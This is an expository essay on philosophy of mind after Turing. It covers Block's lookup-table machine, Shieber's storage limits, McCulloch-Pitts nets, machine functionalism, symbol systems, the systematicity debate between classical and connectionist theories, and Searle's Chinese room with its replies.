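Shannon and McCarthy's preface also described a machine whose method of answering seems to matter a great deal. It has a stored response for every possible sequence of inputs from the questioner and only looks up the right one. They thought that with a suitable "dictionary" it would satisfy Turing's definition, although nobody would ordinarily say that it was thinking.

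*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published by Block in 1981, made the objection famous. Block first improved the definition so that the objection would not depend on a clumsy version of it. A jury may be prejudiced against machines, or too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions about them, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. An intelligent being could also fail the test because it was paralysed or preferred to look stupid. Block therefore considered the view that intelligence is the *capacity* to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might say, and then described an unintelligent machine with exactly that capacity.

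Suppose the test lasts an hour, so that only finitely many conversations are possible. A huge team of programmers goes through everything the interrogator might type first, and writes one sensible reply to each remark. After each reply they go through everything the interrogator might type next, write a reply to each of those remarks, and carry on in this way to the end of the hour. The result branches like a tree. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A few entries could look like this:

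| Interrogator's first remark | Interrogator's second remark | Stored reply to the second remark |
|---|---|---|
| Do you play chess? | Are you any good? | My nephew always beats me. |
| Do you write poetry? | Are you any good? | Only at limericks. |
| Do you write poetry? | Do you write poetry? | You have just asked me that. |

During the test, the machine follows the branch that matches what the interrogator has typed so far and prints the reply it finds there. It gives two different answers to "Are you any good?" because the branch depends on the whole conversation, not just the last remark. The tree has a branch for everything the interrogator could type, so the machine would do as well in Turing's oral examination as Aunt Bertha would.

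Block nevertheless thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant until we learn how he does it. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of programmers, because it only looks things up.

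He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He rules out only kinds of processing that are too simple, however good their results, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours might be fully intelligent.

### How long could a table keep talking?

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose a conversation is 1,000 characters long, about a minute of ordinary speech, and uses only the 26 letters and the space. Each character has 27 possibilities, so there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible strings.

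Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish still leaves too many. Shieber estimates that written English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character only doubles the number of plausible strings. For a conversation of 1,000 characters, that still leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰¹. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so if the interrogator types half of the characters, the tree has about 2⁵⁰⁰ branches, or 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

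Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass under very generous assumptions. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, a conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times every second. Shieber allowed the machine to store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A store with a radius of about 6.9 billion light years, Shieber's figure for the size of the universe, would then hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, enough for a test of about 37 seconds (610 ÷ 16.7). Making the store ten times as wide would add only 0.6 of a second.

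But so large a machine could not use most of its store, because no signal travels faster than light and the reply has to arrive during the test. Smaller machines avoid this problem but hold less:

| Memorising machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring the time signals take | 37 seconds |
| Best size once signals take time | 27 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 25 seconds |
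| One mile in radius | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a million million bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

Only the last row assumes a storage density that engineers might hope to reach. Proudfoot thinks Turing and Newman already answered the objection in the broadcast, when they discussed how long a complete analysis of chess would take. This is slightly generous, since they were talking about searching and not about storing conversations, but the same reasoning applies.

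The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a related point in 2009 using arithmetic. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, so nobody could memorise a table of their totals, but a very short program can add up any of them. If something reliably gives the right totals for lists it has never seen, we can be confident that it isn't looking them up.

Block anticipated the objection about size and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of "bachelor" must be correct for every possible man, not only for those who exist. Likewise, if intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent thing with that capacity must be impossible, not just too big to build. Block also suggested that a smaller machine might do as well as most people if it used the 850 words of Basic English and covered its lapses with tricks like ELIZA's.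 Shieber's figures make this hard to believe of any machine that relies mainly on its table, and the more a machine relies on tricks, the less it resembles the one in Block's argument.

Block is right about the definition, but his argument is much weaker against Moor's reading. As Copeland points out, Turing needed to claim only that whatever plays the game well in the actual world thinks, and Block's lookup table could exist only in a very different world. Good play can still be evidence of thinking even though such a table is possible, just as people accept signed cheques even though they know that a perfect forgery is possible.

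A machine might also succeed by luck, since random typing has a minute chance of producing an hour of sensible conversation. Repeating the test makes such luck far less likely. If a machine could cope with only half of the conversations that an interrogator might start, its chance of getting through twenty chosen at random would be about one in a million. Shieber compares the test to an interactive proof in computer science, in which someone asks unpredictable questions until the chance of error is negligible. A machine that keeps passing almost certainly has a general capacity for conversation, and it is physically impossible for it to have that capacity through memory alone. Shieber adds that this defeats only Block's argument, and that some other argument might still show that the test is not enough.

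### Which inner processes count?

The reply from size works only because it lets us infer something about the inside of the machine. Block anticipated this too. If a defender of the definition adds that the machine must not use a store or a search that grows exponentially, the new definition refers to inner processing, and the defender has accepted psychologism. Shieber can answer that we learn about the processing from the machine's behaviour and some physics, without opening it up. This is a good answer to how we can know that a machine is not a table, but Block asked why it should matter whether it is one.

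With the table excluded, a machine that could converse for an hour would have to build its replies from parts that it reused. It might do so in many ways, just as different programs can imitate Turing's wheel equally well.

Block thought some of these ways might be no more intelligent than the table. He imagined a computer that predicts what a person would type, without an enormous table of conversations, by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. He thought this computer was arguably unintelligent too, because it would be calculating particle paths, not doing philosophy. He suggested the same about machines that simulate a person's nerve cells or psychology. These examples are much less convincing than the table, since such a simulation might contain something corresponding to each step of the person's thinking. Block later conceded to Shieber that his claim about simulating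 a person's inner workings went too far.

To settle cases like these, we need a theory of which inner processes amount to thinking. Block admitted that he did not have one, saying only that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, which might be related to general principles for learning and solving problems. A computational account of mind could provide the theory by specifying what kind of program a thinking thing runs, though Searle devised his Chinese room argument to show that no program could be enough. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block likewise begins with the Turing test as an attempt to define intelligence, then asks how to investigate human intelligence if the mind is a kind of machine.

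Even if a machine certainly thought, that would not show how people think. Towards the end of the broadcast, Jefferson asked whether engineers could build machines that were "anatomically different" but did the same work. Newman replied that existing machines already varied a lot in anatomy, although their logical plans were rather similar. Jefferson concluded that even if we have to accept the result of a machine's actions as thought, we cannot assume that the machine is a replica of any part of a human brain. Turing had little reason to disagree, since he had told Beatrice Worsley the year before that a thinking machine would be a different species from a human being.

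## How did later theorists build a theory of mind on Turing's work?

Block's lookup machine suggests that a theory of thinking must describe what happens inside the thinker, which Turing had deliberately hidden from the interrogator. Several theorists took their description from the 1936 paper, proposing that nerve cells, mental states or thoughts work like parts of a Turing machine. Because they wanted to explain human minds and not just imitate them, they were trying to establish the explanation claim.

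### Nets of idealised neurons

The earliest of these theories appeared seven years before the imitation game. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts (1943) used logic to describe networks of nerve cells. They reasoned that a nerve cell either fires or does not, so the statement "this cell is firing" is always true or false. A cell that fires only when two others fire together represents "and", a cell that needs just one of them represents "or", and a connection that prevents firing represents "not". To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that the whole network operates in equal time steps and that its connections never change.

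Their example was an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there longer. In their net, a cold receptor in the skin excites a relay cell, which fires one step later. Two more cells receive signals from both the receptor and the relay. The "cold" cell fires if both were active on the previous step, which means the cold has lasted for two steps. The "stop" cell fires if the relay was active on the previous step and the receptor was not, which means the cold has just ended, and it then sets off the "warm" cell.

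| Step | Brief touch: cells that fire | Longer touch: cells that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | receptor | receptor |
| 2 | relay | receptor, relay |
| 3 | stop | relay, cold |
| 4 | warm | stop |
| 5 | none | warm |

The brief touch produces only warmth, as it should. The longer touch produces cold, but then a moment of warmth after the object has gone, which does not fit McCulloch and Pitts's description of the illusion. They pointed out that other nets could have produced the same illusion.

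McCulloch and Pitts proved that a certain kind of logical formula can describe every neural net without loops, and that for almost any formula of that kind there is a net that behaves as the formula describes. In a net with loops, activity can circulate indefinitely, so the net can retain a trace of something that happened long ago.

Near the end of the paper, they connected their nets with Turing's machines. A net with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Without a tape, it can compute only some of this. They called these results easy to show and left out the proofs. The main idea is that a net of *n* cells has at most 2ⁿ patterns of firing, so it can replace a Turing machine's finite table but not its endless tape. The adding machine with 33 states, for example, needs at least six cells, because five cells have only 32 patterns.

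McCulloch and Pitts thought this gave Turing's definition "a psychological justification", since whatever an organism can compute, a Turing machine can compute too. The conclusion follows only if real nervous systems are like their nets. They knew that real connections change when an animal learns, and that a cell's readiness to fire varies continuously. They proved that a fictitious net with fixed connections could behave in the same way, but said neither of them regarded the equivalence as "a factual explanation". The mathematician John von Neumann later dropped the assumption that cells never fail, and studied how such nets could still compute reliably.

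McCulloch and Pitts's paper combined Turing's table and tape with a hypothesis about nerve cells. It could not draw on the imitation game, which Turing had not yet proposed. The paper also gives a reason to distrust behavioural tests as evidence for the explanation claim. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that nobody can work out a person's nervous net from a sample of behaviour, because many different nets would behave in the same way.

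### Putnam and the drinks machine

Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traces how the philosopher Hilary Putnam moved from Turing machines made of neurons to a theory of mental states. In 1958 Putnam and Paul Oppenheim suggested, with McCulloch and Pitts in mind, that a Turing machine built from neurons could serve as a model of the brain. Two years later Putnam pointed out that an engineer can describe a Turing machine's parts, while a logician can give its table without mentioning any parts. In the same way, a physiologist might describe a brain while a psychologist describes which mental states follow which.

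Putnam at first used the comparison with Turing machines only as an analogy, to argue that the problem of how mind and body are related is merely verbal, and he denied that human beings are machines. But in a 1962 talk he proposed that mental states really are functional states, a view now called functionalism. On this view, a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material fills that role. He still thought it "somewhat unlikely" that the mind or brain was a Turing machine, because he expected chance to affect which state comes next.

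Putnam's best-known version allows for chance. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. The organism has a table that gives the probability of every possible next state and movement for each current state and set of sensory inputs.

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a much simpler machine, which sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two states:

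| Coin | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine starts in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel and then a dime. The nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into S2. The dime then produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and the machine returns to S1. One could describe S1 as wanting a dime and S2 as wanting a nickel. Nobody thinks a drinks machine wants anything, but machine functionalists make the same kind of claim about people, using a far longer table.

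The table does not specify what S1 and S2 are made of. They could be two positions of a lever or two levels of electric charge, as long as they have the right relations to each other, the coins and the drinks.

Putnam's main argument for functionalism depends on this freedom. Anyone who identifies pain with a physical state of the brain has to find one that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes independently. But the brain-state theory covers all mental states, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical bases in octopuses and mammals. He thought it far more likely that the animals share a pattern of causes and effects.

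This is a good argument for describing mental states abstractly, but it does not show that brains compute. Putnam remarked that a body with an immaterial soul could have the kind of table he had in mind. He also admitted that everything has some such table under some description, and he later used a stronger version of this point to argue against functionalism.

The drinks machine has no tape and is closer to the wheel with a lever and a lamp in Turing's 1950 paper than to his machines of 1936. Putnam explicitly replaced printing on a tape with sensory inputs and movements. Block observes that if people have the full power of Turing machines, their surroundings must supply part of the tape, much as paper does for the human computer. So machine functionalists took the idea of a table of states from Turing, but did not need the universal machine or the imitation game. They added the claim that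 a mental state is a position in such a table.

### How functionalism differs from behaviourism

Because a machine table mentions inputs and outputs, functionalism can look like a complicated form of behaviourism. The behaviourists whom functionalists criticised held that being in a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Block (2007) gives two main differences between the views in *What Is Functionalism?*.

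Functionalists believe that mental states are real causes. Pain, for example, is something going on inside a person that makes them cry out. A strict behaviourist thinks that saying someone is in pain only describes what they would do, just as calling a vase brittle means only that it breaks easily.

Functionalists also define mental states partly by their relations to one another. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if they recognise it as ice cream and do not care more about losing weight. A list of stimuli and responses leaves out these beliefs and other desires. Putnam also imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have trained themselves not to show it, or even be disposed to show it. Perfect pretenders, by contrast, would have the usual dispositions to show pain without feeling any.

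This lets functionalists deny that the lookup machine has Aunt Bertha's thoughts, even if it says whatever she would say, because its inner states are connected to one another quite differently from hers. Putnam still used behaviour as evidence, writing that similar behaviour in two systems is a reason to suspect that they have similar functional organisation. This is close to Moor's reading of the imitation game.

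### One state at a time

Putnam's student Jerry Fodor worked with Ned Block on the best-known criticisms of machine functionalism. In *What Psychological States Are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) pointed out that a machine is in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a person can be thirsty, have a sore foot and believe that it is Tuesday, all at the same time. If each of these were a state in the person's table, nobody could be in more than one of them at once.

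A machine functionalist could let each state in the table stand for a whole combination, so that S17 covered the thirst, the sore foot and the belief together. But thirst would then be a feature shared by a great many states, and the table would not specify that feature. Putnam's proposal about pain partly avoids this difficulty, because he held that an organism is in pain when some of its sensory inputs belong to a special set, whatever else is going on. This seems much less promising for beliefs, because someone can believe that it is Tuesday whatever they are seeing or feeling.

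The other serious problem is that states in a table have no inner structure. Anyone who believes that it is cold and raining can easily infer that it is raining, since the second belief is in some sense part of the first. But if the table lists these beliefs as states S4 and S9, neither contains the other, and the table just happens to include a step between them. People can also think indefinitely many different thoughts, but the table has a finite number of states.

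Functionalists can solve the first problem by replacing the machine table with a psychological theory. Block uses a deliberately silly one: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To define pain without using mental words, one replaces "pain" and "worry" with variables:

*A person is in pain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, x₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and the person is in x₁.*

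A person can be in both states at once, so having several mental states is not a problem. However, the definition no longer refers to a machine or a computation.

Piccinini insists that functionalism and computationalism are separate theories, since functionalism is about what mental states are and computationalism is about what kind of process connects them. In 1965 Fodor explained functional analysis with the example of an engine, in which a valve lifter is whatever opens the valves. That describes a causal role without implying that the engine computes. Fodor later complained that philosophers had often failed to distinguish the two theories, and cited one of his own early works as an example.

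### Newell and Simon's symbol systems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the subject through writing programs. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine that builds symbols into expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions.

Such a system must be capable of designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

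Programmers made designation practical in 1956 by inventing list processing. In a list-processing program, the entry for "Paris" might contain no facts, only the addresses of other lists, such as one for France and one for the Seine, which contain further addresses. Newell and Simon recalled that colleagues asked which list finally held the data and found it strange that there were only symbols that led to other symbols.

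Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to become generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be a symbol system.

A physical symbol system is by definition a kind of universal machine. It can store a description of any process it is capable of and then carry the process out, as Turing's universal machine does with a coded table. But Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis goes far beyond the familiar argument that a universal machine can carry out any computation someone has specified. That argument would apply to any mind whose workings we could specify as a computation, however it was built, whereas their hypothesis is about how the mind is built.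 They credited Turing with showing that a machine could run from a description, but noted that the data in work of that period were only strings of 0s and 1s, which did not designate anything.

The two halves of the hypothesis support different conclusions. Newell and Simon defined intelligent action by what a system does, so their sufficiency claim is much closer to the simulation claim than to the claim that a suitable program has a mind. Their necessity claim implies that human intelligence depends on operations on symbols, which is a version of the explanation claim.

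They also cited programs that played chess, proved theorems or solved puzzles as evidence for sufficiency, and psychological research as evidence for necessity. Researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. Newell and Simon took many of the ideas for a program called the General Problem Solver from such transcripts. A program that matches the transcript of someone's reasoning is better evidence about how people think than one that only gives the same answers, although these programs covered a very narrow range of tasks.

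Newell and Simon also hypothesized that symbol systems solve problems by generating possible solutions and testing them, and that their intelligence consists largely in trying the promising ones first. This resembles Turing's 1948 suggestion that intelligence is mostly search. Newell and Simon used little of Turing's 1950 paper beyond its last sentence, about how much remains to be done, which they quoted at the end of the lecture.

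Newell and Simon said that their physical symbol system hypothesis was "an empirical generalization and not a theorem". But part of their evidence was that nobody had proposed an equally specific rival theory. This was the weakest part of their case because someone could still propose one, and several people did within about ten years.

### How a machine can respect meaning

The laws of physics determine what a brain does, and they don't refer to good reasons. Yet people's thoughts often follow sensibly from one another. The usual explanation, already included in Searle's Primal Story, is that rules about the form of sentences can produce the inferences that their meanings justify. Fodor credited Turing with showing how a mechanism that responds only to the shapes of symbols could apply such rules.

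*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) gives the example of a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears on its tape. If the tape contains "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", the machine writes "A or B or C". It only has to find the "&" and copy what comes before it, but the expression it writes is true whenever the original is true.

According to Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the foundational hypothesis of "classical" cognitive science is that the brain is a machine of this kind. They take thinking to consist of operations on structured symbols, but they do not think the brain has a tape or works on one square at a time.

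The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the resulting theory as combining three ideas: mental representations have a grammar, like sentences; mental processes respond to that grammar; and having a belief or desire means standing in a certain relation to one of these inner sentences. Believing that it will rain and hoping that it will rain involve the same sentence in different roles, while believing that it will snow puts another sentence in the role of a belief.

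Explaining mental states in terms of stored sentences deals with both main problems for machine functionalism. A person can store many sentences at once, and so can have many mental states at once. And the sentence for "it is cold and raining" contains the sentence for "it is raining", so one simple rule covers the inference from the first to the second and countless others like it.

To reach this theory, Fodor had to claim that the symbols are in the head, rather than on paper as they are for the human computer. He and Pylyshyn give two main arguments for this claim.

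### Productivity and systematicity

The argument from productivity starts from the fact that people can understand indefinitely many sentences and think indefinitely many thoughts, although their brains are finite. A finite stock of parts, with rules for combining them, would explain this. For example, the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat can go on indefinitely because the same rule adds each new clause.

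Nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limits on memory and attention, not to limits on what people know about their language. People do better with more time or with a pencil and paper. A Turing machine also keeps its memory separate from its table of rules, so a longer tape lets it solve larger problems with no change to the table.

The argument from systematicity does not rely on infinity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if speakers know the words and a rule for combining them. It would be surprising if people learned a language as tourists learn a phrase book, because a tourist can memorise one sentence without knowing how to say the other.

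Fodor and Pylyshyn then apply the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts probably have the same parts in a different arrangement. They expect this to be true of animals too. It would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square.

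This second argument is stronger because it relies on things people can obviously do. But it gives no direct evidence about what the parts are or how the brain stores and combines them.

### The connectionist reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn were attacking connectionism, the rival view that had appeared since Newell and Simon's lecture. Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own. The network learns by changing the strengths of its connections. These networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's nets and resemble Turing's unorganised machines, but their signals can usually vary by degrees.

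In the sort of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, one unit might stand for "A & B" and another for "A". The first excites the second, so the network can infer "A" from "A & B". But the unit for "A & B" does not contain the unit for "A", and the labels are there only for the reader. A designer could connect the units for one such inference and leave out all the others.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, did not accept that productivity is essential to human thought. They gave the example "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follows the rules of English but hardly anyone can understand at first hearing. (The girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man, and the man moved.) Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the sentence shows only that some structures of this kind are too hard for us, while the nursery rhyme shows that others are easy. They seem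 to be right, but they agreed to leave productivity aside and rest their case on systematicity.

The more important reply is that networks can represent structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to do this. One method, which Paul Smolensky published the same year, combines a pattern for each person or thing with a pattern for its role.

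A toy version needs only four units. Let the pattern for John be (1, 2) and the pattern for the girl be (3, 1). The network adds the lover's pattern to both the first pair of units and the second pair. It adds the loved one's pattern to the first pair and subtracts it from the second:

| Thought | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| The girl loves John | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

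To find the lover, the network adds the two pairs and halves the result. For the first thought, this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the pattern for John. Subtracting the second pair from the first and halving gives (3, 1), the pattern for the girl. No unit stands for John, and his pattern does not appear in the table, but the network can recover it from either thought.

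*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models of this general kind, but finds it unclear whether they meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Systematicity redux* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is inadequate as a theory of thought. If a network explains systematicity by building a classical symbol system out of units, connectionism is only an account of how the brain carries out classical operations. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have been happy with the second outcome, which would give connectionist networks much the same role as McCulloch and Pitts's nets, which could take the place of a Turing machine's table.

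The four-unit example suggests that there are other possibilities. Its parts can change places, but it does not store them as separate symbols the way a tape does. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later objected that such parts are not really present and so cannot cause anything. Their objection is reasonable if a theory of thought needs separate symbols, but systematicity alone does not show that it does.

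A classical machine can also be unsystematic. If its grammar allowed "John" only at the beginning of a sentence, it would accept "John loves the girl" but reject "the girl loves John". Classical theorists therefore have to assume that people's inner grammar contains no such rules, just as connectionists have to assume that people's networks have suitable connections. Today's large language models, which are trained networks, can handle both sentences. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why human minds always have both abilities together, and they never denied that a network could learn both.

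### Keeping the machine and dropping the game

Most people in the dispute over connectionism accepted some computational account of mind. Both sides held that the mind contains representations and that computations turn one into another, but they disagreed about whether the representations are like expressions on a tape. Most of them would not have thought that success in the imitation game settled this, because a classical program and a network might converse equally well. Fodor and Pylyshyn even dismissed storing every pair of inputs and outputs as an inappropriate trick, however well it performed.

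Later theorists judged theories of mind by what those theories explained. Putnam wrote that the presence of the right functional state "actually explains" why an organism behaves as if it is in pain. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended their idealisation about productivity by pointing to the successful work it had led to in linguistics and in theories of reasoning. This is an ordinary scientific standard, so the case for computationalism can weaken as well as strengthen.

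Computational explanations can succeed even if the classical theory is wrong. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) argues that neuroscientists use them to explain how the brain performs tasks that involve representing something. The explanations work because mathematical relations between signals in the brain match relations between the things the signals represent.

Suppose your eyes are turned 10 degrees to the left, and you see a cup 15 degrees to the right of where you are looking. The cup is then 5 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If one group of nerve cells signals the direction of the eyes, another signals the position of the image, and a third responds to the sum of the two, the addition explains how the third group comes to represent where the cup is. This explanation holds whether or not the cells use separate symbols.

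Shagrir accepts that one can view any physical system as a computer, but thinks that this view is useful for brains because so much of what they do depends on representing the world. A storm doesn't need this kind of explanation because its winds don't represent anything. To support a theory that the brain computes a sum, researchers have to record from nerve cells and find that the sum guides what people do. Universality guarantees only that a digital computer could do the same addition.

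## Is running the right program enough for a mind?

If researchers found out exactly what a human brain computes and wrote it as a program, a digital computer could run that program. According to the sufficiency claim, the computer would then have a mind. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, and his example of a man in a room is still the best-known argument on the subject.

### The Chinese room

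Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, the program can answer no, as most people would. The answer isn't in the story, so the program relies on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

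Some people concluded that such a program literally understands the story and that it explains how people understand stories. The first view is a version of the sufficiency claim, and the second is a version of the explanation claim. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called the two views together "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as tools for testing theories about the mind.

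Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, and he follows rules in English for which shapes to pass back in response to which others. He does not know that the first batch describes what happens in restaurants, the second is a story, and the third contains questions about the story. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and both sets of answers look equally good to the people outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

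The man in Searle's room works as Turing's human computer does. If Turing's 1936 analysis is right, he could carry out any program by hand, which is why Searle could aim his argument at "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena" and not only at Schank's work. The room would also do well in the imitation game. The setup resembles Turing's 1948 chess experiment, but Searle used it to show that two systems can give equally good answers even though only one understands anything.

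Churchland and Churchland set out the argument in premises, roughly like this:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules about the shapes of symbols.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Rules about shapes are not enough by themselves to produce contents.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The first premise fits Turing's definition of a machine, and few people would deny the second. The argument depends mostly on the third, which the room is meant to support with the example of a man who has the whole program and still lacks understanding.

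Searle was more cautious about the explanation claim. He admitted that he had not disproved that people understand English by manipulating symbols, and had shown only that nobody had given a reason to believe it. So the Chinese room argument could refute the sufficiency claim without refuting the explanation claim, because a brain might compute and also do something else that understanding requires.

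### The system, the robot and the water pipes

Searle had presented the example to many researchers and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. At Berkeley, people told him that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They argued that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system would not understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

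This conclusion doesn't follow, because what is true of a person need not be true of a process that the person carries out. Someone could memorise a chess program in which numbers stand for the moves, without being told what the numbers are for. They might then beat strong players while sincerely denying that they know how to play chess. Similarly, the universal machine may have far fewer states than the machine it simulates.

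Searle anticipated the reply that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and his critics deny that this settles whether the system understands Chinese. Searle's stronger objection is that the good answers are their only reason to believe in a second understander. Neither the room nor the systems reply shows whether the system understands.

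Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who replies this way has already given up the view that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

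Searle's ignorance matters less here than he thought. If a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with the world, the part of the system that handles the symbol need not know about them, just as vision doesn't require a nerve cell in the visual system to know about eyes. The robot reply may well be right about meaning, but it supports only the weaker claim that a program is enough for a mind if it has the right connections to its surroundings.

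A third group proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle found this odd coming from people who had said that one could understand the mind without studying the brain. He replaced the program with a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after he has turned them all, an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand it, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

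Searle didn't say what the brain's power to produce understanding consists in, and the brain simulator is the hardest case for him. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, so it proves little that no single valve in the simulator does. It is also doubtful that anyone's intuitions about plumbing are reliable for a system with as many valves as a brain has synapses, roughly 100 trillion.

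People at Yale also made Turing's point against Jefferson, that we know about other people's minds only from their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. This is a good reply to anyone who defines understanding as good performance, but it works less well against James Moor, who treats success in the game only as evidence. Searle came close to agreeing with Moor. He accepted that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing more about it, but thought we should stop doing so once we learned that it ran on a formal program.

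Searle rejected the idea that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He accepted that machines can think, since in his view brains are machines that do. He thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, perhaps even if its chemistry were quite different. He compared the question about chemistry to whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll, which only experiments can answer.

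### The luminous room

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they thought his argument failed because its third premise is almost the same as its conclusion. Researchers in classical AI hypothesized that the right manipulation of symbols would produce understanding, and Searle assumed that it would not.

Churchland and Churchland drew a parallel from the history of physics to show how little the example proves. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have argued that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. The critic could then have described a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this makes electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but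 it is pitch-black.

The room does contain waves of the same kind as light, but the man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. If he moves it up and down once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. In the 1860s this reply would have sounded like an excuse. Maxwell could only have said that the critic was begging the question and that physicists should find out whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does.

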